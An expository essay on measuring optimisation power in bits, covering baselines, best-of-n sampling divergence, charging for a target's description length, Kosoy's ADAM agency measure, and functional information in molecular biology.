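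Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, noticed in 2012 that a complete description of the final state of the world includes the process itself. No outcome with the process is therefore identical to any outcome without it. The observer has to describe outcomes coarsely enough to leave the process out, for instance by recording only where the visitor is at noon.

Altair finds the operation less artificial than Demski does. A walker who expects forest at the top of a hill and finds rows of suburban houses can use that earlier expectation as a baseline. To judge how capable a friend is, one can imagine what a typical person would have done in the same position. Altair also points to averaging over many possible runs, as in his counterfactual score. This removes the need to find and delete the optimiser first, because its own runs are only a small part of the average. Altair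 accepts that this still requires a measure over the possible runs, since he thinks optimisation only means anything relative to some expectation.

Somebody's score depends heavily on whether they are compared with chance or with a typical person. If one random answer in a million solves a puzzle and one adult in four can solve it, a solution scores about 20 bits against chance but 2 bits against adults. Yudkowsky thinks people often use a typical person as the baseline without noticing. Solutions that are obvious to humans seem effortless, so people give them little credit, even though a chimpanzee might never find them. He offers this as one reason why people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. They were comparing machines with what any person finds obvious, and most programs did worse than that.

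### Whether knowledge abolishes optimisation

One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to using any baseline. The more an observer knows about how an agent works, the less its results surprise them. This seems to imply that learning about an agent makes its results less optimised, and that an optimisation algorithm doesn't count as one to the person who wrote it, because they know where it will end up.

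Altair replied that the score measures how surprised an observer would be if they believed that no optimiser was present, not how surprised they actually are. For example, someone who writes a program to sort ten numbered cards knows for certain what the result will be, but can still calculate that a random shuffle has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of producing it, which gives a score of 21.8 bits. A stranger who uses the same baseline gets the same score. This answers the objection as long as the observer states the baseline.

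The participant objected that this was like defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predict well, which doesn't explain what atoms are. Altair answered that Yudkowsky had supplied a measure of optimisation rather than a definition, in the same way that length is a property of objects but doesn't define what an object is. Altair defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, and the bits only measure how far it moves.

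Another participant thought that length was a bad comparison, because length is a property of the object, while a probability depends on who is estimating it. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but it scores the same in both places if the baseline gives equal weight to every possible state of the world. To score it higher in the desert, the observer needs a baseline in which tacos are rarer there, and the participant argued that finding such a baseline is "the entire problem". This criticism is fair, because the formula converts an assumption about difficulty into bits but does not supply the assumption. An observer can often get it from data, for example by measuring how often people who are not looking for a taco come across one.

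### Power and effort

A second group of objections concerns effort. In the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a critic objected that exhaustive search would always win. Armstrong replied that the outcome takes time limits into account. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

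The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. For example, a lock with a twelve-digit code has a trillion possible codes, so opening it scores 39.9 bits. A machine that tries a million codes a second is certain to open it within twelve days, but has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of opening it in ten minutes. Armstrong accepted this consequence. The score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power, and the definition fails only if someone wants to measure the power of an algorithm on its own.

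Even for a complete system, the score does not measure how sophisticated the method was. Another participant compared two tasks. In one, a program receives two numbers and must find what to add to the first to get the second. In the other, it receives a logical formula and must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. If each task has one correct answer among all strings of forty binary digits, each scores 40 bits. Yet a pocket calculator can do the first, while no known method can do the second quickly for every formula.

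A program that plays a solved game still exerts optimisation power, because random moves are no more likely to match its play once somebody has proved it correct. By 2008 a program could play checkers from the standard opening position with a proof that its moves were correct. To show the absurdity of giving less credit for any problem that some mind finds easy, Yudkowsky remarked that playing checkers must therefore take no optimisation power, since a computer can do it as mechanically as water runs downhill. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* took this literally, and Yudkowsky explained that he considers the program the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

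The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation from wealth and power, which also produce unlikely results. A later reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password of an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein. Another described a brilliant AI on a disk that cannot affect anything outside it, so the AI would score nothing. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he does not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain.

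The choice of baseline can deal with part of Hanson's problem. If we compare the idiot with people who also have the password, rather than with people who lack it, the score no longer includes what the money itself can do. Most of the score disappears, and the rest measures only how he uses the money. Neither baseline helps with the AI on the disk, because its ability would become visible only if somebody gave it a task it could affect.

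A reader who returned to Yudkowsky's essay years later admitted to having long confused power with effort. Power is what other people notice when a mind changes the world, regardless of what happens inside that mind. Effort depends on the search method and the resources each step uses.

### Dividing by resources

Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing the bits by the resources used made little sense, and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the division was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per calculation, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. The comparison with blind search is evidence for his view, since a blind search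 would need about a trillion times as many tries to gain the extra 40 bits, while the second mind needed only twice as many calculations.

He was not convinced that production functions would do better. They work best for inputs and outputs that people can exchange at a price, such as computing time, whereas an essay or a memory has no close substitute. Market prices also depend on how well traders value things, so they cannot measure the intelligence of the economy that sets them. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He used this to compare human engineers with natural selection, and expected the engineers to produce far better designs if they had the same 3.85 billion years and number of experiments.

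Dividing by time alone is no better. Richard Kennaway suggested bits per second in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, but noted that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would multiply its score by a billion without making it intelligent.

How much work a search takes also depends on the landscape. One reader compared a program that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the landscapes are the same size, both programs get the same score, although the second task seems harder. The reader proposed averaging over a whole class of landscapes, in which the simple climber would often get stuck on a minor peak. Yudkowsky answered that no space is easy or hard in itself, except for random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves down in small steps, while a human can calculate where the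 bottom is and jump straight there.

*The program is still there* (2026) considers methods that search for a program that generates a given sequence, using no information about a candidate except its score. Under certain conditions, the work such a search requires in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Knowledge of the problem's structure reduces the remaining work at best one for one. Much of a clever search's advantage over a blind one may therefore come from what its designer already knew.

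### What random trials buy

Random selection can itself achieve quite a lot if someone draws many times and keeps the best result. Suppose the outcomes are continuous, so that ties never happen. For each draw, let u be the baseline share of outcomes at least as good. Under the baseline, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws is the one with the smallest u. Its average score is

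(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ ln 2 bits.

This gives an average of 1.44 bits from luck alone for a single draw, 10.8 bits for 1,024 draws, and 20.8 bits for about a million. Each doubling of the number of draws adds roughly one bit, so an average of 100 bits would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> draws. An observer who sees 10.8 bits should therefore check the number of draws before crediting the process with any skill.

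Developers of language models use this procedure under the name best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward function rates them, and the developers keep the one with the highest rating. To measure how far this moves the model from its usual behaviour, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. The standard formula is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

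where a nat is the unit that comes from natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. For 1,024 draws the formula gives 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

The formula comes from comparing how likely an answer is with and without the selection. If an answer beats a share F of the model's ordinary answers, selection multiplies its probability density by nF<sup>n−1</sup>. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same expression. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The factor can never exceed n, so with 1,024 draws no answer can contribute more than 10 bits, and with one draw the divergence is zero. Yudkowsky's score has no upper limit and can be high for a single lucky draw.

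The direction of the divergence greatly affects its size. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n nats for the opposite direction, which puts the baseline first, as Garrabrant's original measure does. For 1,024 draws, this bound is about 1,466 bits, because selection makes poor answers almost impossible and divergence in this direction weights that change heavily.

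*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the standard formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many draws the developers make, the divergence can't exceed one bit, which corresponds to getting the better answer every time. The formula keeps growing with the number of draws and reaches 8.6 bits at 1,024. The average of 10.8 bits also fails here, because the better answer never scores more than one bit.

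The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, Beirami and colleagues' bound puts the error for 1,024 draws at no more than 0.003 bits. If the best answer is common enough to appear many times, the error has no limit. Beirami and colleagues also tested Google's language model Gemma 9B on a few hand-picked prompts. When the answers varied little, as with a question about the capital of France, the formula's value was already too high at around 20 draws.

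Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing until an answer reaches a fixed threshold. If an ordinary answer reaches it with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and its divergence is exactly log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) bits. This equals Yudkowsky's score for an outcome right at the threshold. With w = 1/1,024, the procedure takes 1,024 draws on average and its divergence is 10 bits. Its answer loses to a fresh ordinary answer once in 2,048 comparisons, against about once in 1,025 for the best of 1,024. So it gets better answers than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but also moves further from the model's usual behaviour.

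### Comparing a search with a blind one

Random draws also provide a baseline for measuring other searches. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use it to describe biological intelligence. They divide the resources that a random walk through the problem space would use by the resources that the organism uses, and define search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. An organism that uses a thousandth of the random walk's resources scores 3.

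The lock with the twelve-digit code shows how efficiency differs from bits of optimisation. A person who enters random codes, sometimes repeating one, needs a trillion tries on average. An exhaustive search never repeats a code and needs half as many, so its efficiency is 0.3 with random entry as the baseline. A locksmith who hears a click at each correct digit needs about 66 tries and has an efficiency of 10.2. All three open the lock and score 39.9 bits. The critic who said that exhaustive search wins was right about the bits, but bits don't measure the number of tries, which efficiency takes into account.

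The ratio also needs a baseline, so the observer must decide how the random walker moves and whether to count steps, time or energy. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) had already proposed comparing algorithms with brute force, but with a separate ratio for each of computing steps, memory, symbols and communication. Separate ratios avoid the need to convert memory into units of time, but they can leave two searches unranked if one is faster and the other uses less memory. Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept this kind of partial ordering.

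Anyone who reports a number of bits should state these things beside it:

- the outcome space, including how finely it distinguishes outcomes and where it stops;
- the ordering, and whether the observer chose it before seeing the result;
- the baseline, with the data or mechanism behind it and, for continuous outcomes, the quantity that it treats as uniform;
- what the observer removed to get the baseline, and which knowledge, money and tools stayed in it;
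- whether the number is the score of one result, an average or a divergence, and for a divergence, which distribution comes first;
- how many attempts the process made, and what they cost in time, computation or energy.

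## Why every outcome fits some target, and how to charge for naming one

An observer who chooses the ordering after seeing the result can put that result alone at the top. Its score is −log<sub>2</sub> P, where P is the baseline probability of that outcome. The thirty tosses scored 30 bits this way, because a mind might have wanted exactly that sequence. No other ordering could give the outcome a higher score, because the target always includes the outcome itself and so is at least as probable. If outcomes vary continuously, as Altair points out in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, every result scores infinitely many bits, since a single point has probability zero.

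The *unknown-target problem* is that, without a rule for choosing the ordering, every outcome looks optimised. When all outcomes are equally likely, the score is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it depends only on the size of the outcome space.

Statisticians call this kind of mistake the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. A milder version is easy to commit by accident. Suppose an observer would find any of 1,024 mutually exclusive patterns remarkable, and each has a probability of one in 1,024. One of them is certain to occur, and an observer who considers only that one will give it a score of ten bits. But specifying which pattern occurred also takes a ten-bit message. Subtracting the message's length from the score leaves zero, which is correct because some remarkable pattern was bound to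 appear.

### Preferences that explain any behaviour

Robin Hanson raised the problem in 2008, in the first comment under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. He wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we start with a narrow enough prior, meaning the probabilities we assign to possible preferences before seeing any behaviour. He found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice.

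Yudkowsky replied that beliefs about a system's preferences are worth having when they let an observer predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He thought this was possible even for aliens or natural selection, because most things that people usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences from one observation to the next. Members of one kind, such as humans, also tend to want similar things. Another commenter was less confident, arguing that people's ideas of what an intelligent being should want come from their own preferences, so anyone speculating about an alien or artificial mind has to justify any limits they place on what it might want.

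In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky puts the same test in terms of messages. Suppose one person is describing events to another, and can begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is. Mentioning a mind is worthwhile only if this opening shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. It doesn't for thirty random-looking coin tosses, which take 30 bits to send, one for each toss. The sender could instead say that a mind wanted a certain sequence and got it, but specifying that sequence would still take 30 bits.

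The theory of rational choice has the same problem. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy describes it for policies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. For any policy, there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, which makes the policy optimal whatever the agent believes about the world. A rock that lies still, for example, is optimal under a utility function that rewards lying still. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from similar reasoning that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function, even to an observer who prefers simple explanations, but Kosoy argues that it can.

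Altair rejects the idea of solving this problem by allowing only some orderings, because a programmer could write an algorithm that tries to move a system up any ordering, and a definition of optimisation should cover that algorithm. He adds that people who measure optimisation usually have an ordering already, since they want something themselves or worry that another process threatens what they want. They chose the ordering before looking, so they can use Yudkowsky's formula as it stands. Yudkowsky's traveller, who comes across alien machinery in space, can't use it that way without an ordering chosen beforehand. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair includes the objective measurement of optimisation among the problems that guide his work.

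### Twenty heads and a rival explanation

Altair's solution comes from probability theory, where the same puzzle is an old one and appears in a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. A fair coin gives every sequence of twenty tosses the same probability, 1 in 1,048,576, so twenty heads are as likely as any particular mixed sequence of heads and tails. Yet someone who sees twenty heads in a row stops believing that the coin is fair. Altair explains that they already had in mind, perhaps without noticing, the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. Under that hypothesis, the sequence had probability 1.

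Bayes' theorem shows how far the observer should change their mind. For two hypotheses A and B,

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ its probability under B).

Altair doesn't think he has ever seen an unfair coin in real life, so he should start with low odds on the always-heads coin. Suppose he starts at 10,000 to 1 against it. Twenty heads in a row multiply the odds in its favour by 1,048,576, which brings them to about 105 to 1 in favour. An observer would still prefer the fair coin only if they had started at more than about a million to 1 against the always-heads coin.

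| Odds of an always-heads coin at the start | Odds after twenty heads |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,049 to 1 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 105 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 to 954 |

In logarithms, twenty heads supply 20 bits of evidence, and starting odds of 1 to 10,000 use up 13.3 of them.

A jumbled sequence also has probability 1 under some hypothesis, namely that someone rigged the coin to produce it. But there are 1,048,576 possible rigged coins, one for each sequence. Suppose an observer puts the odds that the coin is rigged for some fixed sequence at 1 to 10,000, and has no reason to favour any sequence over another. Each rigged coin then gets about a millionth of that probability. Seeing the sequence multiplies the odds of the matching coin by 1,048,576, which cancels the division, so the odds of rigging are still 1 to 10,000. Altair calls the prior of such a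 coin infinitesimal, but the argument only requires that the rigged coins share a limited total probability. The always-heads coin ends up with higher odds after a run of heads because it starts with far more than an equal share, which is justified since a coin with two heads is easy to make.

Altair then applies the argument to optimisation, where the rival hypotheses are chance and an optimiser. If a system ends up in a state that looks special, an optimiser probably explains this better than chance does. If the state looks like any other, a mechanism could have aimed at exactly that state, but such a mechanism was very improbable beforehand. As he admits, the observer must judge by intuition which states look special, and may miss a pattern. For example, HHTTHTTHTTTTHHHHHHTHHTHTHTHTTT looks like an ordinary run of tosses, but with heads as 1 and tails as 0 it gives the first thirty binary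 digits of π, and anyone who learns this will immediately stop believing that a fair coin produced it.

Altair proposes treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs higher priors. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A program that computes thirty digits of π is longer than the digits themselves, but one that computes a million digits is far shorter than the digits it prints.

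### Charging for the target

The same idea gives a rule for targets. Before looking at the outcome, the observer fixes a language in which each target has a name made of binary digits, called its codeword. The number of digits in the codeword is the target's *description length*. The observer then calculates

net bits = bits of optimisation − description length of the target,

and may report the best value among all the targets that contain the outcome.

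The language has to be prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, so anyone reading a string of them can tell where one ends and the next begins. The condition also limits how many short codewords there can be. If a target with description length ℓ contributes 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the contributions of all the targets add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

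To see why it holds, imagine tossing a fair coin to produce an endless string of binary digits. The string begins with a given codeword of length ℓ with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. It can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The contributions are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so they add up to at most 1. The four codewords above contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which already add up to 1, so the code can't include a fifth.

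It follows that chance yields m or more net bits with probability at most 2<sup>−m</sup>. Take a single target with description length ℓ. It can yield m net bits only if it scores at least m + ℓ bits before the charge, so its baseline probability is at most 2<sup>−(m+ℓ)</sup>. That is also the greatest possible chance of hitting it. Now consider every such target in the language. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. So the probability that some target yields m or more net bits is at most

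Σ 2<sup>−(m+ℓ)</sup> = 2<sup>−m</sup> × Σ 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> ≤ 2<sup>−m</sup>,

where the last step is Kraft's inequality. A result with 20 net bits therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline, even if the observer searched the whole language for the most flattering target after seeing the result.

A codeword can also name a whole ordering, such as "the more heads, the better". The target then depends on how many heads came up, but the observer needs no extra bits to state that number. For any fixed ordering, chance reaches k or more bits with probability at most 2<sup>−k</sup>, which is all the proof requires.

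### Thirty tosses in a small language

A simple language for describing thirty tosses can have two kinds of codeword. Those that start with 0 have four more digits, which pick one of sixteen familiar patterns from a list. Those that start with 1 have thirty more digits, which give an exact sequence. A familiar pattern therefore takes 5 bits to name, and an exact sequence takes 31. Each group contributes 1/2 to Kraft's sum, so the sum reaches its maximum of 1.

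Suppose the list includes "all heads", "the same forwards and backwards", "the first binary digits of π" and "the more heads, the better".

| Result | Best target | Bits | Description length | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty heads | all heads | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| The digits of π | the first binary digits of π | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| A palindrome with no other pattern | the same forwards and backwards | 15 | 5 | 10 |
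| Twenty-five heads in no special order | at least as many heads | 12.6 | 5 | 7.6 |
| A sequence with no listed pattern | that exact sequence | 30 | 31 | −1 |

The sequence that a mind might have wanted now scores −1 instead of 30. An observer can still claim that a mind wanted it, but naming it takes more bits than the 30 it originally scored.

By the bound, the probability of scoring 25 net bits by chance is at most about one in 34 million. The actual probability is lower. Each of the sixteen entries can give this score to at most one sequence, so at most sixteen of the 1,073,741,824 sequences qualify, or about one in 67 million.

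Net bits are also the number of bits that a target saves in a description of the outcome. Altair noted in his draft that it needed a section showing how Kolmogorov complexity covers every optimisation criterion that a computer can evaluate. The core of the argument is short when all outcomes are equally likely. To describe a sequence with twenty-five heads, the sender can state the ordering and then the sequence's position in it. There are 174,437 sequences with at least twenty-five heads, so the position takes 17.4 bits. The ordering takes another 5, so the total is 22.4 bits instead of 30, a saving of 7.6. The sender also needs a few more bits to indicate how long the position number is. Apart from those extra bits, an outcome that ranks very high in any ordering with a short description must itself have a shorter description than a typical outcome. This is Yudkowsky's message test with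 the bits in the opening counted.

### Patterns that nobody has found

The small language has codewords only for patterns its author thought of. A programming language would be ideal, because it has a codeword for every pattern a computer can generate. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. If one existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first sequence whose shortest program is at least a million bits long. That short program would itself be a program for the sequence, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

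An observer can still use the rule, because any program they find puts an upper limit on the description length. The net bits they calculate from it are therefore no more than the ideal figure, and the bound of 2<sup>−m</sup> still holds. But failing to find a short program doesn't show that there is none. The digits of π, for example, can look patternless to someone who doesn't recognise them.

The choice of language also matters. When a commenter asked Altair whether "non-random" depends on who does the compressing, he answered that Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the choice of universal computer. The lengths given by two programming languages can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can begin with an interpreter for the other. The interpreter adds little to a description of many megabytes, but it could be far longer than the 30 bits needed to record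 thirty tosses, so two careful observers may disagree completely about whether a short sequence is random.

The bound still holds for each person who fixed their language in advance. It fails for someone who tries eight languages after seeing the outcome and reports the best result, unless they also count the three bits needed to specify which language they chose.

### Targets with long descriptions

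A low score doesn't prove that a process had no target. Suppose a spy lays out thirty coins to send a message in cipher. The spy produces exactly the intended sequence, but an observer without the key has to spell it out in full, so the score is −1. Sometimes an observer can shorten the description by referring to something in the world. The code of a twelve-digit lock takes 40 bits to write down, which cancels the 39.9 bits scored for opening the lock, but "the lock is open" may take far fewer bits to state.

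Altair gives a reason to expect optimisers' targets to have fairly short descriptions. A process that stores its ordering inside itself is only one part of the system, so the ordering has to be much smaller than a full description of the system's state. This limit is weak, since a brain is a tiny part of a city and can still hold very complicated preferences. The argument also doesn't cover natural selection, which stores no ordering.

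Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *Optimization*, asked whether an AI could discover what humans consider right by searching for a simple utility function behind the observed facts. He added that the function would be far from simple. If it took a million bits to state, no result worth fewer than a million bits could give it a positive score. An observer would need more evidence, such as seeing the process reach the same target repeatedly, because they count the description's length against the score only once.

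### Crystals and two-headed coins

Simple physical regularities can score very highly. When salt crystallises, its atoms form a repeating grid that is easy to describe briefly and that a random arrangement would practically never match, so a grain of salt has an enormous number of net bits relative to random arrangements. Thirty heads from a two-headed coin score 25 net bits, although nobody steered the tosses.

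In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky sees no need to say that a two-headed coin wants to come up heads when one can say that it always does. He thinks it is better to describe a system as optimising than to describe its mechanics when an observer who disturbs it can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The coin fails this test because each toss is as predictable as the final tally.

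Strictly, then, net bits are evidence against the baseline. If the observer learns that the coin has two heads and corrects the baseline, thirty heads score 0 bits before the charge for naming the target and −5 after it. A short description isn't enough for a positive score, because the outcome must also be rare under the baseline. Altair can accept the result for crystals, since he already counts balls rolling into basins as optimisation. To find what he calls a "bona fide optimizer", he suggests checking whether the process reaches its target in other environments, or looking inside it for a stored criterion, sensors and actuators.

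### From rarity to evidence

Evidence against the baseline isn't necessarily evidence for an optimiser. Subtracting the bits needed to name the target doesn't answer the reader who compared Yudkowsky's score to a p-value, because the net score still depends on the baseline probability of doing at least this well.

That reader's example was a 10-bit result where an optimiser should have achieved at least 100 bits. Suppose the optimiser fails once in 10,000 attempts, and that its failures produce random outcomes. It will score around 10 bits only if it fails, so it is 10,000 times less likely than chance to produce such a result. The observer should therefore divide the odds that an optimiser was involved by 10,000.

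Even if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, the score somewhat overstates the evidence that an optimiser was at work. Suppose an optimiser is equally likely to score in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100 bits. Its probability of scoring between 10 and 11 bits is then 1/100, compared with 1/2,048 for chance. The ratio is 20.5, which is 4.4 bits of evidence. A score between 30 and 31 bits gives 24.4 bits of evidence. The shortfall is about 5.6 bits whatever the score, so it matters much more for a weak result than for a strong one.

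In one model, net bits can be used directly as a measure of the evidence for an optimiser. Suppose an optimiser picks its target from the observer's language, with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> for a target of description length ℓ. It always hits the target, and its outcomes within the target follow the baseline distribution. An outcome with m net bits is then at least 2<sup>m</sup> times as likely under this optimiser as under chance. For thirty heads in the small language, the factor is at least 33.6 million. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 10 million that such an optimiser controlled the coin would end with odds of at least 3.4 to 1 in favour. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how optimisers choose and hit their targets, so an observer who doubts those assumptions needs a better model.

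### Scoring a policy instead of an outcome

Kosoy uses a similar calculation to ask whether a program is pursuing a goal. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, treat an agent as a program G, and write G* for the policy that it follows. To judge G, one needs a loss function L, for which lower values are better, a prior ζ over ways the world might be, and a baseline ξ from which to draw policies at random. In simplified notation, and with the logarithm in bits, their measure of intelligence is

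g(G) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[L(π, ζ) ≤ L(G*, ζ)].

The expression after the logarithm is the probability that a random policy π has an expected loss at least as low as G's. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, G scores 10 bits. This is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes, ranked by expected loss.

Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior as the baseline, such as the Solomonoff prior, which gives a policy a probability of roughly 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> if its shortest program is ℓ bits long. This baseline is much harder to beat than random moves. Random moves almost never produce a good game of chess, but a random program occasionally contains a method for choosing good moves. A policy therefore scores highly only if short programs can't do as well.

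If nobody knows what the agent wants, Kosoy gives each candidate utility function U a weight proportional to

2<sup>−K(U)</sup> ÷ Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[π does at least as well as G* according to U],

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The logarithm of this weight is the net bits of the candidate: how rare it is to do so well, minus the cost of stating the goal. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to state, and a random policy achieves as much with probability 2<sup>−500</sup>. The candidate has 300 net bits. The contrived goal of following exactly this policy might take 900 bits to state, and a random policy would match it with a probability of about 2<sup>−900</sup>. That leaves nothing, just as the small language leaves nothing for a patternless sequence.

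The proof for outcomes also works for policies. If a policy is drawn at random from ξ, the probability that some utility function gives it m or more net bits is at most 2<sup>−m</sup>. The observer can therefore search through all the candidate utility functions without making random policies look purposeful.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also charges for the beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent. Contrived beliefs can justify any behaviour as easily as contrived goals can, since lying still is the best policy for anyone who expects every movement to end in disaster. Kosoy calls the resulting quantity the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

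ADAM(π) = max<sub>U, M</sub> [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum covers all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M is a universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program. It fixes the agent's beliefs, because worlds with shorter programs on M count as more probable. The observer looks for the goal and beliefs that leave the largest difference between the simplest policy that does as well and the cost of the interpretation.

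A policy's ADAM score can exceed the policy's description length by at most a constant, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the description that contribute to agency. The constant depends on the universal computer the observer uses to measure complexity, but changing that computer shifts every score by only a limited amount. She contrasts this with an earlier intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which has no such guarantee.

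Many properties of ADAM are still unknown. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies will score low. She doubts that there is any canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, and hopes for a stable answer only when a policy is highly agentic. For ideal agents, she conjectured that any two utility functions that fit the same policy must agree in a certain local sense. She later noted that this conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

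Another weakness is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that plays chess perfectly by searching every possible game to the end can be quite short, since most of it consists of the rules. Stating the goal of winning also requires those rules, so perfect play leaves few net bits, even though no real computer could finish the search. Kosoy accepts that ADAM inherits the unrealistic assumptions of the theory behind it, and expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure suited to agents with limited computing power.

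## The same count in molecular biology and in arguments for design

Biologists who look for useful molecules can name their target before they start and then measure in a laboratory how rare it is. In 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's posts, the molecular biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure of this rarity, which he called *functional information*. RNA, like DNA, is a chain of units called nucleotides, and short strands of RNA called aptamers bind firmly to particular molecules. Many different strands can sometimes do the same job (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A strand has high functional information if few others could replace it.

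Robert Hazen, a mineralogist, developed the idea with Szostak and others. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, rank all possible sequences by how well they perform some function, and call this the degree of function, E. If F(E) is the fraction of sequences that perform at least as well as E, then

functional information = −log<sub>2</sub> F(E).

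This is Yudkowsky's formula. The outcome space is the set of possible sequences, the ordering ranks them by degree of function, and the baseline makes every sequence equally likely.

Their first example is a ten-letter message that reports a fire on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would quickly bring the fire brigade to roughly the right place. There are 26<sup>10</sup> possible strings, so such a message has about 37 bits of functional information (they print 36). FIREHELPME might get a weaker response, and many more strings do at least that well, so it has fewer bits. A longer message doesn't always have more bits. Once the first 22 letters give the full address, any letters can follow, so extra length no longer makes a working message rarer.

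The calculation requires knowing how well every possible sequence functions, or at least a fair sample of them. Hazen and colleagues got such a sample from Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They generated ten million random programs and checked what each could compute. Of the programs around a hundred instructions long, roughly one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which corresponds to about 10 bits. A sample of ten million can't measure anything rarer than one in ten million, so the method can't measure more than about 23 bits.

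They also counted how often each program of 300 instructions performed one particular logical operation. As this count increased, the functional information jumped just above 48 and again just above 58, and it did so whenever they repeated the experiment. They suspect that programs can do the task in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum count, and that a jump occurs where the count exceeds one of these maximums. When they instead ranked strings of 100 random digits by the number of 1s, the functional information rose without jumps.

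### How rare a working molecule is

To find out how often random proteins do anything useful, Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about six trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids. Their target was any protein that binds to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encodes it, so that they could copy the proteins that bound ATP. They then ran the mixture through a column containing ATP, kept what stuck, copied it and repeated these steps.

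*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2 per cent of the proteins stuck to the column after eight rounds. The selection yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, which resembled neither each other nor any known biological protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10<sup>11</sup> is functional, which corresponds to 36.5 bits. Dividing four by six trillion gives 40.4 bits, but the experiment probably lost some proteins that bind, so the true figure should be lower.

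There are 20<sup>80</sup> possible chains of 80 amino acids, so it takes 346 bits to specify one of them exactly. If the estimate of one in 10<sup>11</sup> is right, about 10<sup>93</sup> of these chains would pass the same test as a given successful protein. Treating that protein's exact sequence as the target would therefore overstate its functional information by about 309 bits.

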